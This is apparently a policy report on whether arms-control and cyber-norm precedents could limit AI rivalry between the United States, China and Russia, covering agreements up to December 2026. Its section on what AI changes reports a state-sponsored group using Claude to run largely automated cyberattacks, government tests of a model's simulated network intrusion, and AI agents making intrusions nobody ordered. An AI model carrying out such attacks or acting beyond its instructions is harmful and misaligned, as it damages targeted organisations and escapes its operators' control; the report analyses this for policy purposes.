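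New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November but announced no limits. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China has more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and wants them to make large cuts before it accepts any limit. Equal limits are an obvious choice for two countries with similar arsenals, but not for three with such unequal ones. Beijing could object in the same way to a limit on AI that left the United States ahead.

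### Blinding lasers: a ban before the weapon spread

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Several countries had worked on such weapons, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale, but no army had used them widely. The protocol came into force in 1998, and China, Russia and the United States have all joined. It has held so far without inspections.

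Armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers, which helped it hold. They may still use lasers to find targets, guide bombs or dazzle an enemy temporarily, and they have plenty of other ways to disable a soldier. The ban also defines the prohibited weapons by what they are designed to do, so it didn't depend on predicting how lasers would develop. Scharre and Lamberth recommend this approach for new technologies. They contrast it with the Hague declaration of 1899 against gas-filled projectiles, which left a loophole for gas released from canisters, a method Germany used in the First World War.

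The ban on blinding lasers is a weak precedent for AI. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2015 that it was a weak precedent for autonomous weapons, which are much harder to do without. No major war has tested the ban either. Scharre and Lamberth suspect that armies would soon start blinding soldiers on purpose if lasers used for other purposes began to blind them by accident.

### A code of coexistence that each side read its own way

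Three days after signing the ABM Treaty, Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Mutual Relations, the nearest Cold War precedent for a written ethic of coexistence. Its twelve points committed the two countries to "peaceful coexistence", restraint, and doing their utmost to avoid military confrontation. They also agreed that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with these aims.

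In Soviet doctrine, "peaceful coexistence" already meant ruling out war between the superpowers while continuing the struggle between social systems, including by supporting revolutionary movements abroad. Moscow also valued the text as American recognition that the Soviet Union was an equal. Many Americans came to read the text as a promise not to exploit conflicts in poorer countries.

The first test came in October 1973, when Soviet leaders learned that Egypt and Syria were about to attack Israel and flew out their advisers' families without clearly warning Washington. When Brezhnev later threatened to send troops to the region, the United States put its nuclear forces on alert. Kissinger then worked to shut the Soviets out of the peace talks, which gave them a grievance of their own. From 1975 Moscow supported Cuban troops in Angola while the CIA secretly funded their opponents, and each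 government could accuse the other of seeking unilateral advantage.

The political scientist Alexander George later argued that the document gave a false impression that the two countries agreed on the rules. The navies' rules for encounters at sea, signed the same week, named specific manoeuvres and lasted much better.

### How far do the nuclear precedents carry over?

Critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons can cite many differences. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and lists the differences they acknowledge: AI has civilian uses, private companies play a leading role, the technology changes faster than treaties do, and no event like Hiroshima has persuaded governments that they face a shared danger. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* finds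 that even nuclear diplomacy has had no recent scare to match those that drove Cold War negotiators.

Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful without being a template. It can provide concepts, such as deterrence, for describing a new rivalry, help people avoid past mistakes, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. This reply is persuasive but easy to overstate. Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and drew recommendations from it, so the review was unlikely to find many authors who thought such comparisons pointless. The claim is also hard to disprove, because it counts an analogy as useful whether or not it fits.

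Researchers disagree about which particular lessons from nuclear treaties apply to AI. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expects checking an AI treaty to involve important problems similar to the nuclear ones, such as protecting secrets and tracking items that also have civilian uses. In Hatz's summary of the argument, these problems could become manageable if states focus on chips and prepare verification methods early. Others in the review point out that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation, and that a trained model can spread as a file. AI therefore has no close equivalent to counting missile launchers from space.

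The conflict between transparency and security does carry over to AI, because it doesn't depend on anything nuclear. It may even be worse for AI, because an inspector with full access to a trained model might be able to copy it, while one who measures a missile can't take the missile away. Cooperation on safety faces the same conflict. Hatz cites a study by Ding, which found that sharing complex nuclear safety technology required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

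One study Hatz reviews concludes that Moscow rejected the 1946 American plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The study also concludes that a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. Like Moscow in 1946, Beijing will probably judge any cap on AI by whether it freezes the American lead.

The Basic Principles failed for a reason that had little to do with missiles, and a promise not to seek unilateral advantage in AI would fail for the same reason, because each government regards its own progress as legitimate. A ban on software designed to cut off civilian power, modelled on the laser protocol, would at least prohibit an act that both governments could recognise. But a state could write such software in an ordinary office, and its rival might know as little about it as the West knew about Biopreparat.

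## Did agreed cyber norms change what states do?

Governments have already tried to agree on rules for cyberweapons. Like AI weapons, cyberweapons are easy to copy and hide, hard to trace, and often aimed at civilian targets, so cyber norms are a closer precedent than missile treaties. The norms are also more than ten years old, long enough to compare what states promised with what they did.

### The eleven norms of 2015

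In June 2015 experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven norms, which the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) describes as voluntary and non-binding. They fall into three groups:

- Three limit what a state may do or allow. It should not intentionally damage another state's critical infrastructure. It should not harm another state's emergency response teams (the specialists who deal with cyber incidents) or use its own teams for attacks. And it should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for wrongful cyber acts.
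- Four concern dealings between states. They should cooperate to keep cyberspace stable, help each other prosecute criminals and terrorists, answer requests for help from a state whose infrastructure is under attack, and weigh all the evidence about an incident, including doubts about who caused it.
- Four concern a state's duties at home. It should protect its own infrastructure, respect human rights online, keep hidden flaws out of products and malicious tools out of circulation, and encourage people to report security weaknesses.

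Washington had pushed for the norm against damaging infrastructure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*. The norm is worded narrowly. It covers only acts that already violate a state's obligations under international law, so it forbids nothing new. It also applies only to intentional damage or disruption, so an intruder who enters a power company's network and leaves dormant software there has not obviously broken it.

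The norm failed its first test within six months. Russia's expert accepted it in June 2015. The blackout in Ukraine described earlier, which the United States blames on Russian officers, followed that December. Russia denied responsibility, so it never had to argue that the norm allowed the attack and could keep supporting the norm at the United Nations.

### From temporary groups to a permanent forum

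The next group of experts failed to produce an agreed report in 2017, mainly because its members disagreed about how international law applies to cyber operations. The General Assembly then set up two rival processes, a US-backed expert group and a Russian-backed working group open to all states. Both finished in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms.

A second working group adopted its report by consensus on 11 July 2025. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) reaffirms the same eleven norms and leaves proposals for new ones to later talks. It notes that AI models have made malicious cyber activity easier, but sets no rule about them. It also leaves each state to decide which of its infrastructure counts as critical, so a rival may not know in advance which targets the norm protects.

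The working group's successor is a permanent body called the Global Mechanism. It held its organisational session in March 2026 and its first full meeting in July. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the Mechanism's thematic groups for 7–11 December. Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* reports that the Mechanism will meet in full every year and review its work every five years. The thematic groups can draft recommendations, but the Mechanism has no inspectors and no power to punish anyone.

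Members of the UN forum already disagree about what it is for. At the July meeting, Russia and some other states wanted any new rules to be legally binding, while most Western states, led by the United States, wanted them to stay voluntary, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии*. Members also disagreed about who may attend. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that 92 outside organisations applied to take part and member states blocked 50 of them. Russia alone objected to 43. Kommersant adds that European states turned away some Russian applicants. Security companies often detect an attack before governments understand it, so a forum without them will know less about who is keeping the norms.

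### What did Washington and Beijing promise each other?

The best test of whether a cyber norm can restrain a rival is a separate understanding that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced on 25 September 2015. American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing American companies' designs and business plans and passing them to Chinese competitors.

The United States gradually increased the pressure on China to stop this. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, the first time it had brought such charges against foreign officials. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let him freeze the property of people behind serious cyberattacks, and by late summer newspapers were reporting that he was preparing to use it against Chinese companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*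 records that nine days before the summit he called the alleged thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop".

According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), the United States and China agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the cyber theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets, to give its companies a commercial advantage. Each would answer the other's requests for help with investigations. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well this was working, and there would be a hotline for disputes.

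The phrase "knowingly support" left room for excuses. Obama told reporters that Xi had said he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of each of 1.3 billion people, and that Obama accepted this. But in Public Papers of the Presidents' *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama also says that sanctions remain available and that the question is whether actions will follow words.

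### What did FireEye count?

Nine months later the American security company FireEye published the best-known evidence on compliance, *Redline Drawn* (2016). The report covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, going back to early 2013. FireEye counted a compromise whenever one of these groups got into a victim's network from outside. It drew on investigations of break-ins, networks it monitored for customers and data from its own products. It linked intrusions to China through clues such as working hours, language settings, shared tools and the choice of victim.

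FireEye found 262 compromises, 182 of them in the United States. The monthly figure fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report, took the decline as a sign that China was keeping its word.

The last monthly figures probably exaggerate the fall. FireEye's investigators reported that victims in 2015 typically took 146 days to discover an intruder, so a report published in June 2016 would have missed many of that spring's break-ins. FireEye could also see only its customers and the victims who called it in. Still, slow discovery can't explain a decline that was already visible in 2014. FireEye also had little to gain by inventing a decline, because its business depended on intrusions. International Business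 Times' *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reports that later in 2016 the company cut its forecast of annual revenue from at least $780 million to at most $728 million.

Some hacking of companies continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In several cases the intruders collected passwords or prepared files for removal, but FireEye didn't see the files leave. These cases are hard to judge because the promise forbade theft for commercial advantage, and an outsider who sees a break-in doesn't know what the intruder eventually took or who received it.

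### Compliance, reorganisation or concealment?

FireEye concluded that the September 2015 agreement was only one of several influences on the fall in Chinese hacking. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and extended to 25 other countries. If China's promise had caused the decline, hacking should have dropped after September 2015 and mainly in countries to which China had made such a promise. FireEye did see a further drop just before Xi's visit, which it thought might have been meant to avoid embarrassment.

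The reorganisation of the Chinese military fits the wide geographical spread better. Xi was taking control of cyber operations and punishing officers who used state resources for their own profit, and some of the earlier theft may have been for private gain. The timing fits less well, because the biggest reform, which put cyber operations under a new Strategic Support Force, came only on 31 December 2015. The charges against the five officers in May 2014 came much closer to the start of the decline.

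Concealment explains part of the fall too. FireEye describes one group that replaced its tools after a public report exposed them in late 2014, although it found no coordinated change across the 72 groups. American prosecutors later described intrusions from the supposedly quiet period:

- In November 2017 they charged three men from a Guangzhou security company with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble, a maker of navigation technology. They dated a theft of Trimble's commercial files to January 2016. The charges didn't accuse the Chinese government.
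- In December 2018 they charged two men from a group known as APT10, which they said worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The group had allegedly broken into firms that manage other companies' computers, starting around 2014, and used them to reach those firms' clients.
- In July 2020 they charged two more men with hacking hundreds of companies and other targets over a decade, partly for themselves and partly for the same ministry.

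These are allegations, and most of the accused have never faced an American court. But Trump administration officials said in 2018 that China was violating the understanding. The pattern suggests that the work moved from soldiers to the ministry and its contractors, who were harder to catch, so FireEye would have missed some of it.

Most likely, American pressure and Xi's campaign to control his own forces reduced careless, large-scale theft, and the promise helped keep it down for a while. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, also gave the threat of sanctions part of the credit, according to NDTV. The threat produced the promise and gave Beijing a reason to keep it, so their effects are hard to separate. By 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less goodwill left to lose. Punishment was also slow, with the APT10 charges coming about three years after the promise.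 In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with one round a year, three unpunished rounds raise the patience needed for restraint from 0.5 to 0.79.

### Volt Typhoon and the American power grid

In May 2023 Microsoft reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called Volt Typhoon, had broken into infrastructure organisations in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. Guam has major American bases that would matter in a war over Taiwan. In February 2024 American agencies and their partners in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand said the group had entered communications, energy, transport and water networks, in some cases at least five years earlier. Because the targets had little value for ordinary spying, the agencies believed the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war.

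China denies this. In three 2024 reports, its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center called Volt Typhoon an American invention, meant to win budgets for spy agencies and contracts for security companies, and blamed a criminal gang for the intrusions. China has also accused America of cyberattacks. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they said worked for America's National Security Agency and accused them of attacking the Asian Winter Games and infrastructure in the surrounding province. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the same agency of a long campaign against the centre that keeps the country's official time, on which power grids and banks depend.

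The evidence for Volt Typhoon is stronger, since several governments and private companies have examined the intrusions and published technical details. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024 had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, which the Americans present took as an indirect admission. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States, too, had entered a rival's infrastructure, placing disruptive software in Russia's power grid. Trump denied the report.

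The 2015 norm concerns damage and disruption, and no known Volt Typhoon intrusion has cut off power or water, so neither country has to say that it is breaking the norm. The norm has not visibly stopped either country from preparing an attack, and deterrence explains at least as well as the norm does why neither has carried one out.

### Why did espionage stay outside the norms?

States left ordinary spying out of the norms because they all do it and none wants to stop. International law has no general ban on peacetime espionage. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers whom officials linked to China had stolen the personnel records of more than 21 million people. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said you had to "kind of salute" the Chinese for it, and that American spies would have done the same given the chance.

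Washington therefore asked for a narrower rule, against spying for commercial profit. Obama said his own government didn't do this, so the United States had to change little to keep the promise. China had to change more, because its state owns many large companies and wants to catch up in technology. It is also hard for outsiders to tell commercial spying from other kinds. FireEye often found intruders taking data, such as navigation technology, that could serve military, security and economic aims equally well.

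Spying can even help rivals coexist, as it did when satellites let Washington and Moscow check each other's missiles. Allowing it in cyberspace is riskier because spies and saboteurs both begin by breaking into a network. A satellite can only observe, but an intruder who can read a water company's files may also be able to shut down its pumps. The victim has to guess whether the intruder came to spy or to sabotage, and in a crisis it will probably assume sabotage.

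### What does AI change?

In November 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The model also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found secrets that were already public. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to check its account. China says it opposes hacking.

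If the account is right, the number of skilled people a state employs will no longer limit how many targets it can attack at once. Attribution may also get harder. Anthropic could watch this campaign because the attackers were using its service. A state that ran a model on its own computers, which could be one that anyone can download, would leave no such record with an American company. Investigators should also learn less from clues such as working hours and language settings, which FireEye relied on, when the attacker is software that works all night in any language.

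The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how quickly this ability is growing. In April 2026 it published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in a simulated attack on a company network. The Institute estimated that the 32-step exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. These results don't show that Mythos Preview could successfully attack a well-protected company, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms.

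The Institute also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves, measured by how long a human expert would need. In late 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and in May it reported that the newest models were ahead of both trends. Yearly meetings at the United Nations are slow by comparison, since the length would grow nearly threefold between meetings at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

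AI also makes it easier for a state to deny that it acted "knowingly", a term on which both the UN norms and the 2015 understanding rely. A government can already blame patriotic hackers or contractors, and it will soon be able to blame a program that exceeded its instructions. Sometimes this will be true, since AI agents have made intrusions that nobody ordered.

### Which norms had an observable effect?

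| Norm | Observable effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No cyber theft for commercial advantage | Probably some, for about two years | Detected intrusions fell, but the fall began before the promise |
| No damage to critical infrastructure | None on Russia in Ukraine; unclear between the United States and China | Ukraine lost power; no known Chinese or American attack has cut off the other's |
| No harm to emergency response teams | Unknown | No prominent breach, but perhaps little temptation either |
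| No wrongful use of a state's territory | Little | States have acted mainly when it suited them |
| Answer requests for help | Brief | Russia made arrests at American request in 2022 |

CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* is harsher, arguing that state behaviour has not meaningfully changed. Its main example is the fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020, sometimes under the protection of local authorities. Its claim that nothing has happened is too strong, since Chinese pressure led to the handover of tens of thousands of suspects from Myanmar starting in 2023. But China was protecting its own citizens and would probably have acted without any UN norm.

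The Russian arrests followed more personal diplomacy between the American and Russian presidents. In May 2021 a ransomware gang based in Russia or nearby shut down a pipeline that supplied much of the fuel on America's east coast. The next month Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that he said should be off limits to cyber-attacks. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested members of REvil, another ransomware gang, and said it was acting at Washington's request. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and the cooperation ended.

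Unlike the eleven norms, the understandings with Xi and Putin each began with an American president naming a specific kind of act to the one leader who could restrain it. The president also implied that ignoring the warning would have consequences. Both understandings seem to have worked for a time, but neither outlasted the relationship that produced it. Leaders could use the same method to set a rule against AI-run attacks on infrastructure, but the rule would also have to cover planting dormant software, which neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to give up.

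## What have the AI powers agreed so far?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a line for warning each other about AI incidents. Two years earlier they had agreed that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. None of these commitments is legally binding, and Russia has not joined any of them. The table lists the main agreements and votes since 2023 and gives the numbers of the candidate rules each one relates to.

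| Date | Parties | Content | Form | Candidate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | About 60 states, including the US and China | Call for responsible military use of AI | Written, not binding | None directly |
| Nov 2023 | The US and, by late 2024, 57 others, but not China or Russia | Political Declaration on testing and supervising military AI | Written, not binding | 4 (machine-started military action), in part |
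| Sep 2024 | About 60 states, including the US but not China | Blueprint for military AI | Written, not binding | 4, in part; 6 (non-state groups) |
| Nov 2024 | US and China | Humans decide on nuclear use | Written, in each side's own summary; not binding | 1 (nuclear use) |
| Late 2025 | 118 states at the UN; the US and Russia opposed | Human control over AI in nuclear command | Written, not binding | 1 |
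| Feb 2026 | 35 states, without the US or China | Principles for military AI | Written, not binding | 4, in part |
| May 2026 | US and China | Government talks on AI | Spoken, then announced by each side; not binding | 6, in the American account |
| Sep 2026 | US and China | Regular dialogue and an incident channel | Written, in two separate texts; not binding | 5 (incident warnings) |
| Oct 2026 | 163 states at the UN | Call to negotiate on autonomous weapons | Written, not binding | 4, in part |
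| 19 Nov 2026 | US and China | Humans involved in military decisions | Spoken, reported by the US only; not binding | 4 |
| 19 Nov 2026 | US, China and Russia | Nuclear war must never be fought; talks on nuclear risks | Written, not binding | None directly |
| 21 Nov 2026 | 128 parties to a UN weapons convention, including all three | Two years' work on an instrument on autonomous weapons | Written, legal status left open | 4, in part |

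Nothing in the table forbids interference with a rival's nuclear command (rule 2) or AI-run attacks on civilian infrastructure (rule 3). The closest thing to rule 3 is still the 2015 cyber norm.

### Declarations with many signatories

The first agreements on military AI had many signatories, but the two leading AI powers have since stopped joining such agreements. In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. The hosts had not invited Russia.

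The United States launched its own Political Declaration at the same summit and published the final version that November. Under the declaration, armed forces should test their AI systems rigorously, have senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The February draft also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out. It was the draft's clearest rule, and removing it probably made the text easier to sign.

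China declined to endorse the document from the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed a list of 20 principles, and this time the United States declined as well. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. That could plausibly explain why they would avoid a strict treaty, but it is a poor reason to reject non-binding principles that would have restricted armies very little. Washington's general dislike of international rules on AI seems a more likely explanation, at least for the American refusal.

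American votes at the United Nations changed in the same way. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with the United States in favour and Russia against. In November 2025, under Trump, the United States joined Russia in opposing a similar resolution in the First Committee, which handles disarmament. The committee approved it by 156 votes to 5, and China abstained. In October 2026, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. Such resolutions are recommendations, so the votes show how many governments want a rule but do not create one.

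The vote on AI in nuclear command was much closer. In late 2025 the Assembly asked nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of command systems that use AI, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of its own nuclear weapons, so it may have objected to states without nuclear weapons setting terms for those that have them.

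### One sentence on nuclear weapons

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. The talks produced very limited consensus and no agreement, according to Geopolitechs (2024), which translated the Chinese summary. Six months later, at a summit in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that they also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

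The sentence on nuclear weapons is still the best evidence that the two governments can share a rule on AI, because both included it, in similar words, in their official summaries. But neither summary specified what human control required or provided for further talks on the subject. Biden also had only two months left in office, so building on the promise fell to a successor who had taken no part in it.

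### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. Most of the announced results concerned trade. Four days after he left, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two leaders had also agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

The two sides described the purpose of the talks differently. Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). This is close to the sixth candidate rule. The Chinese spokesman spoke more vaguely of promoting AI's development and improving its governance. The texts that followed in September contained no protocol on non-state groups, so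 in practice the two sides had agreed in May only to talk.

### Washington in September: one deal, two texts

The talks began in September, alongside trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called them candid and constructive. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, names the chairs as Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Officials from China's foreign ministry, the State Department and the White House had led the earlier talks in Geneva. The new chairs are more senior, but neither runs an army, and both also negotiate over tariffs and chips, so a trade dispute could easily hold up their work on AI.

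Xi then made a state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. The two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed on AI, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
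| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

Apart from the name, the texts match almost word for word, which suggests that officials negotiated them line by line. Neither defines an incident, requires a government to report one, or mentions weapons. The two countries had therefore agreed to build the equipment for the fifth candidate rule without accepting a duty to use it.

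The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi had "seemed to like" the name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording". Beijing continued to write "AI". The name hardly matters, but the episode is a reason for caution when an American official says Xi has agreed to something that China has not published.

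The day after Xi's visit ended, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Five days after the visit, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought that the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve together. He thought cooperation was harder because China was close enough to the United States to believe it could catch up.

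Expectations for the next round differed. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the two countries should define a major risk, settle which incidents to report and how quickly, and decide what would happen to a side that failed to report. This list came partly from people close to the Chinese negotiators. If it reflected Beijing's position, China wanted firmer obligations than the United States did, at least on incidents.

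### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Two versions of this promise were quoted earlier, in connection with the radar-hunting swarm. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* includes a third, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The third is the easiest to keep, because a general who orders an attack has complied even if software then chooses every target.

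Trump's own remarks were vaguer. Frudd reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference on 20 November. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He doesn't mention weapons in any of these quotations. The White House had not answered The Epoch Times' questions about the agreement when Frudd's article appeared.

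Bessent described an agreement about military decisions. But in the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi's call for human control concerns AI's safety risks in general.

Bessent may still have been right. Xi had accepted human control of nuclear use in 2024, and a promise limited to "major" operations would restrict China little. Xi might have given a private assurance that his officials preferred not to publish. But both governments had put the 2024 nuclear promise in writing, and in September the White House had described a polite Chinese answer about terminology as an agreement. The safest reading is that the two leaders discussed human control and neither objected to it. If China later fielded a weapon that broke Bessent's version of the promise, the United States could not cite a Chinese text.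 It would find its own breach harder to explain, because its treasury secretary had announced the rule on television.

### The declaration with Russia

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi later the same day. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, all three repeated an older statement that nobody can win a nuclear war and that states must never fight one. They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but gave no date. They also supported reform of the United Nations, larger supplies of fuel and immunity for state officials in international courts.

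The declaration doesn't mention the wars in Ukraine and Iran or propose negotiations on cutting nuclear arsenals. The Korea Times reports no provision on AI either. This looks like a missed opportunity, because one more sentence could have committed Russia to keeping humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, which the other two have promised but Russia has not.

The five oldest nuclear powers used the same words about nuclear war in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began threatening Ukraine's supporters. Putin said that the Shenzhen declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the reaffirmation positive but asked for "action on disarmament diplomacy". Such action may still come from the foreign ministers' staff, since China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, promised that the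 three countries would keep coordinating at working level.

### Chips, countermeasures and "whoever wins"

On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Earlier controls focused on chip sales. The new rules also restrict remote access, including through data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. The most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is still the H200. Bessent called it second-tier and said there were few Chinese orders for it.

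China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, of which China has strong ones available. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until late November, and that the wider trade truce was due to expire in January. The article also says China could renew its controls on rare earths, which many American factories need.

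None of this broke an agreement on AI. Bessent insisted that human control of military operations had "nothing to do with competition", and a minimal ethic does leave rivals free to compete. He also said the United States must stay ahead and blamed Chinese models for any AI-based attack.

According to Frudd, Trump said at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins," a view that is harder to reconcile with lasting rules. A leader who believes this has less reason to fear later retaliation. Trump says many things that his government doesn't act on, but the chip rules are what one would expect from a government that partly believed this.

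### How much depends on two men?

Trump and Xi have relied heavily on their personal relationship. Xi greeted Trump at Shenzhen airport with a hug, breaking nearly five decades of precedent, and Trump told him that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times, called Trump "Xi's best option", because Beijing thought divisions within his administration were driving the latest chip curbs. Bessent had voiced different views on the curbs from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, but later played down the differences.

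This relationship probably helped the summit go ahead despite the chip dispute. If relations had been colder, new controls three days before a meeting might have led China to cancel the AI talks. But Trump has about two years left in office, and the earlier cyber understandings with Xi and Putin didn't last.

Trump's position at home had also weakened, as his party lost control of Congress in the midterm elections in early November. Analysts cited by The Korea Times thought he had gone to Shenzhen partly to restore his standing. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the result hadn't changed Trump's basic approach to China. But it does limit what he can deliver. Congress can write chip controls into law, and a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The Democratic leader there, Charles Schumer, called the meeting with Putin and Xi "a historic embarrassment". The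 new Congress might also take up Senator Mark Kelly's two bills on human judgment in AI-assisted warfare, which had not passed by November. If they became law, they would outlast Trump's promises to Xi, but nothing similar would bind China.

Informal deals don't need Senate approval, so more of them are likely. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve talks. But Chan considered an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

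### Did the dialogue meet?

United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. In an opinion piece in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) still described the round as forthcoming and proposed that it address what developers must do before they release a system. As of 5 December, there was no confirmation that the meeting had taken place. There is also some doubt about which meeting would count as the "next exchange". In September, The Korea Times took the term to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. If that is correct, both governments kept to their timetable whether or not their experts met.

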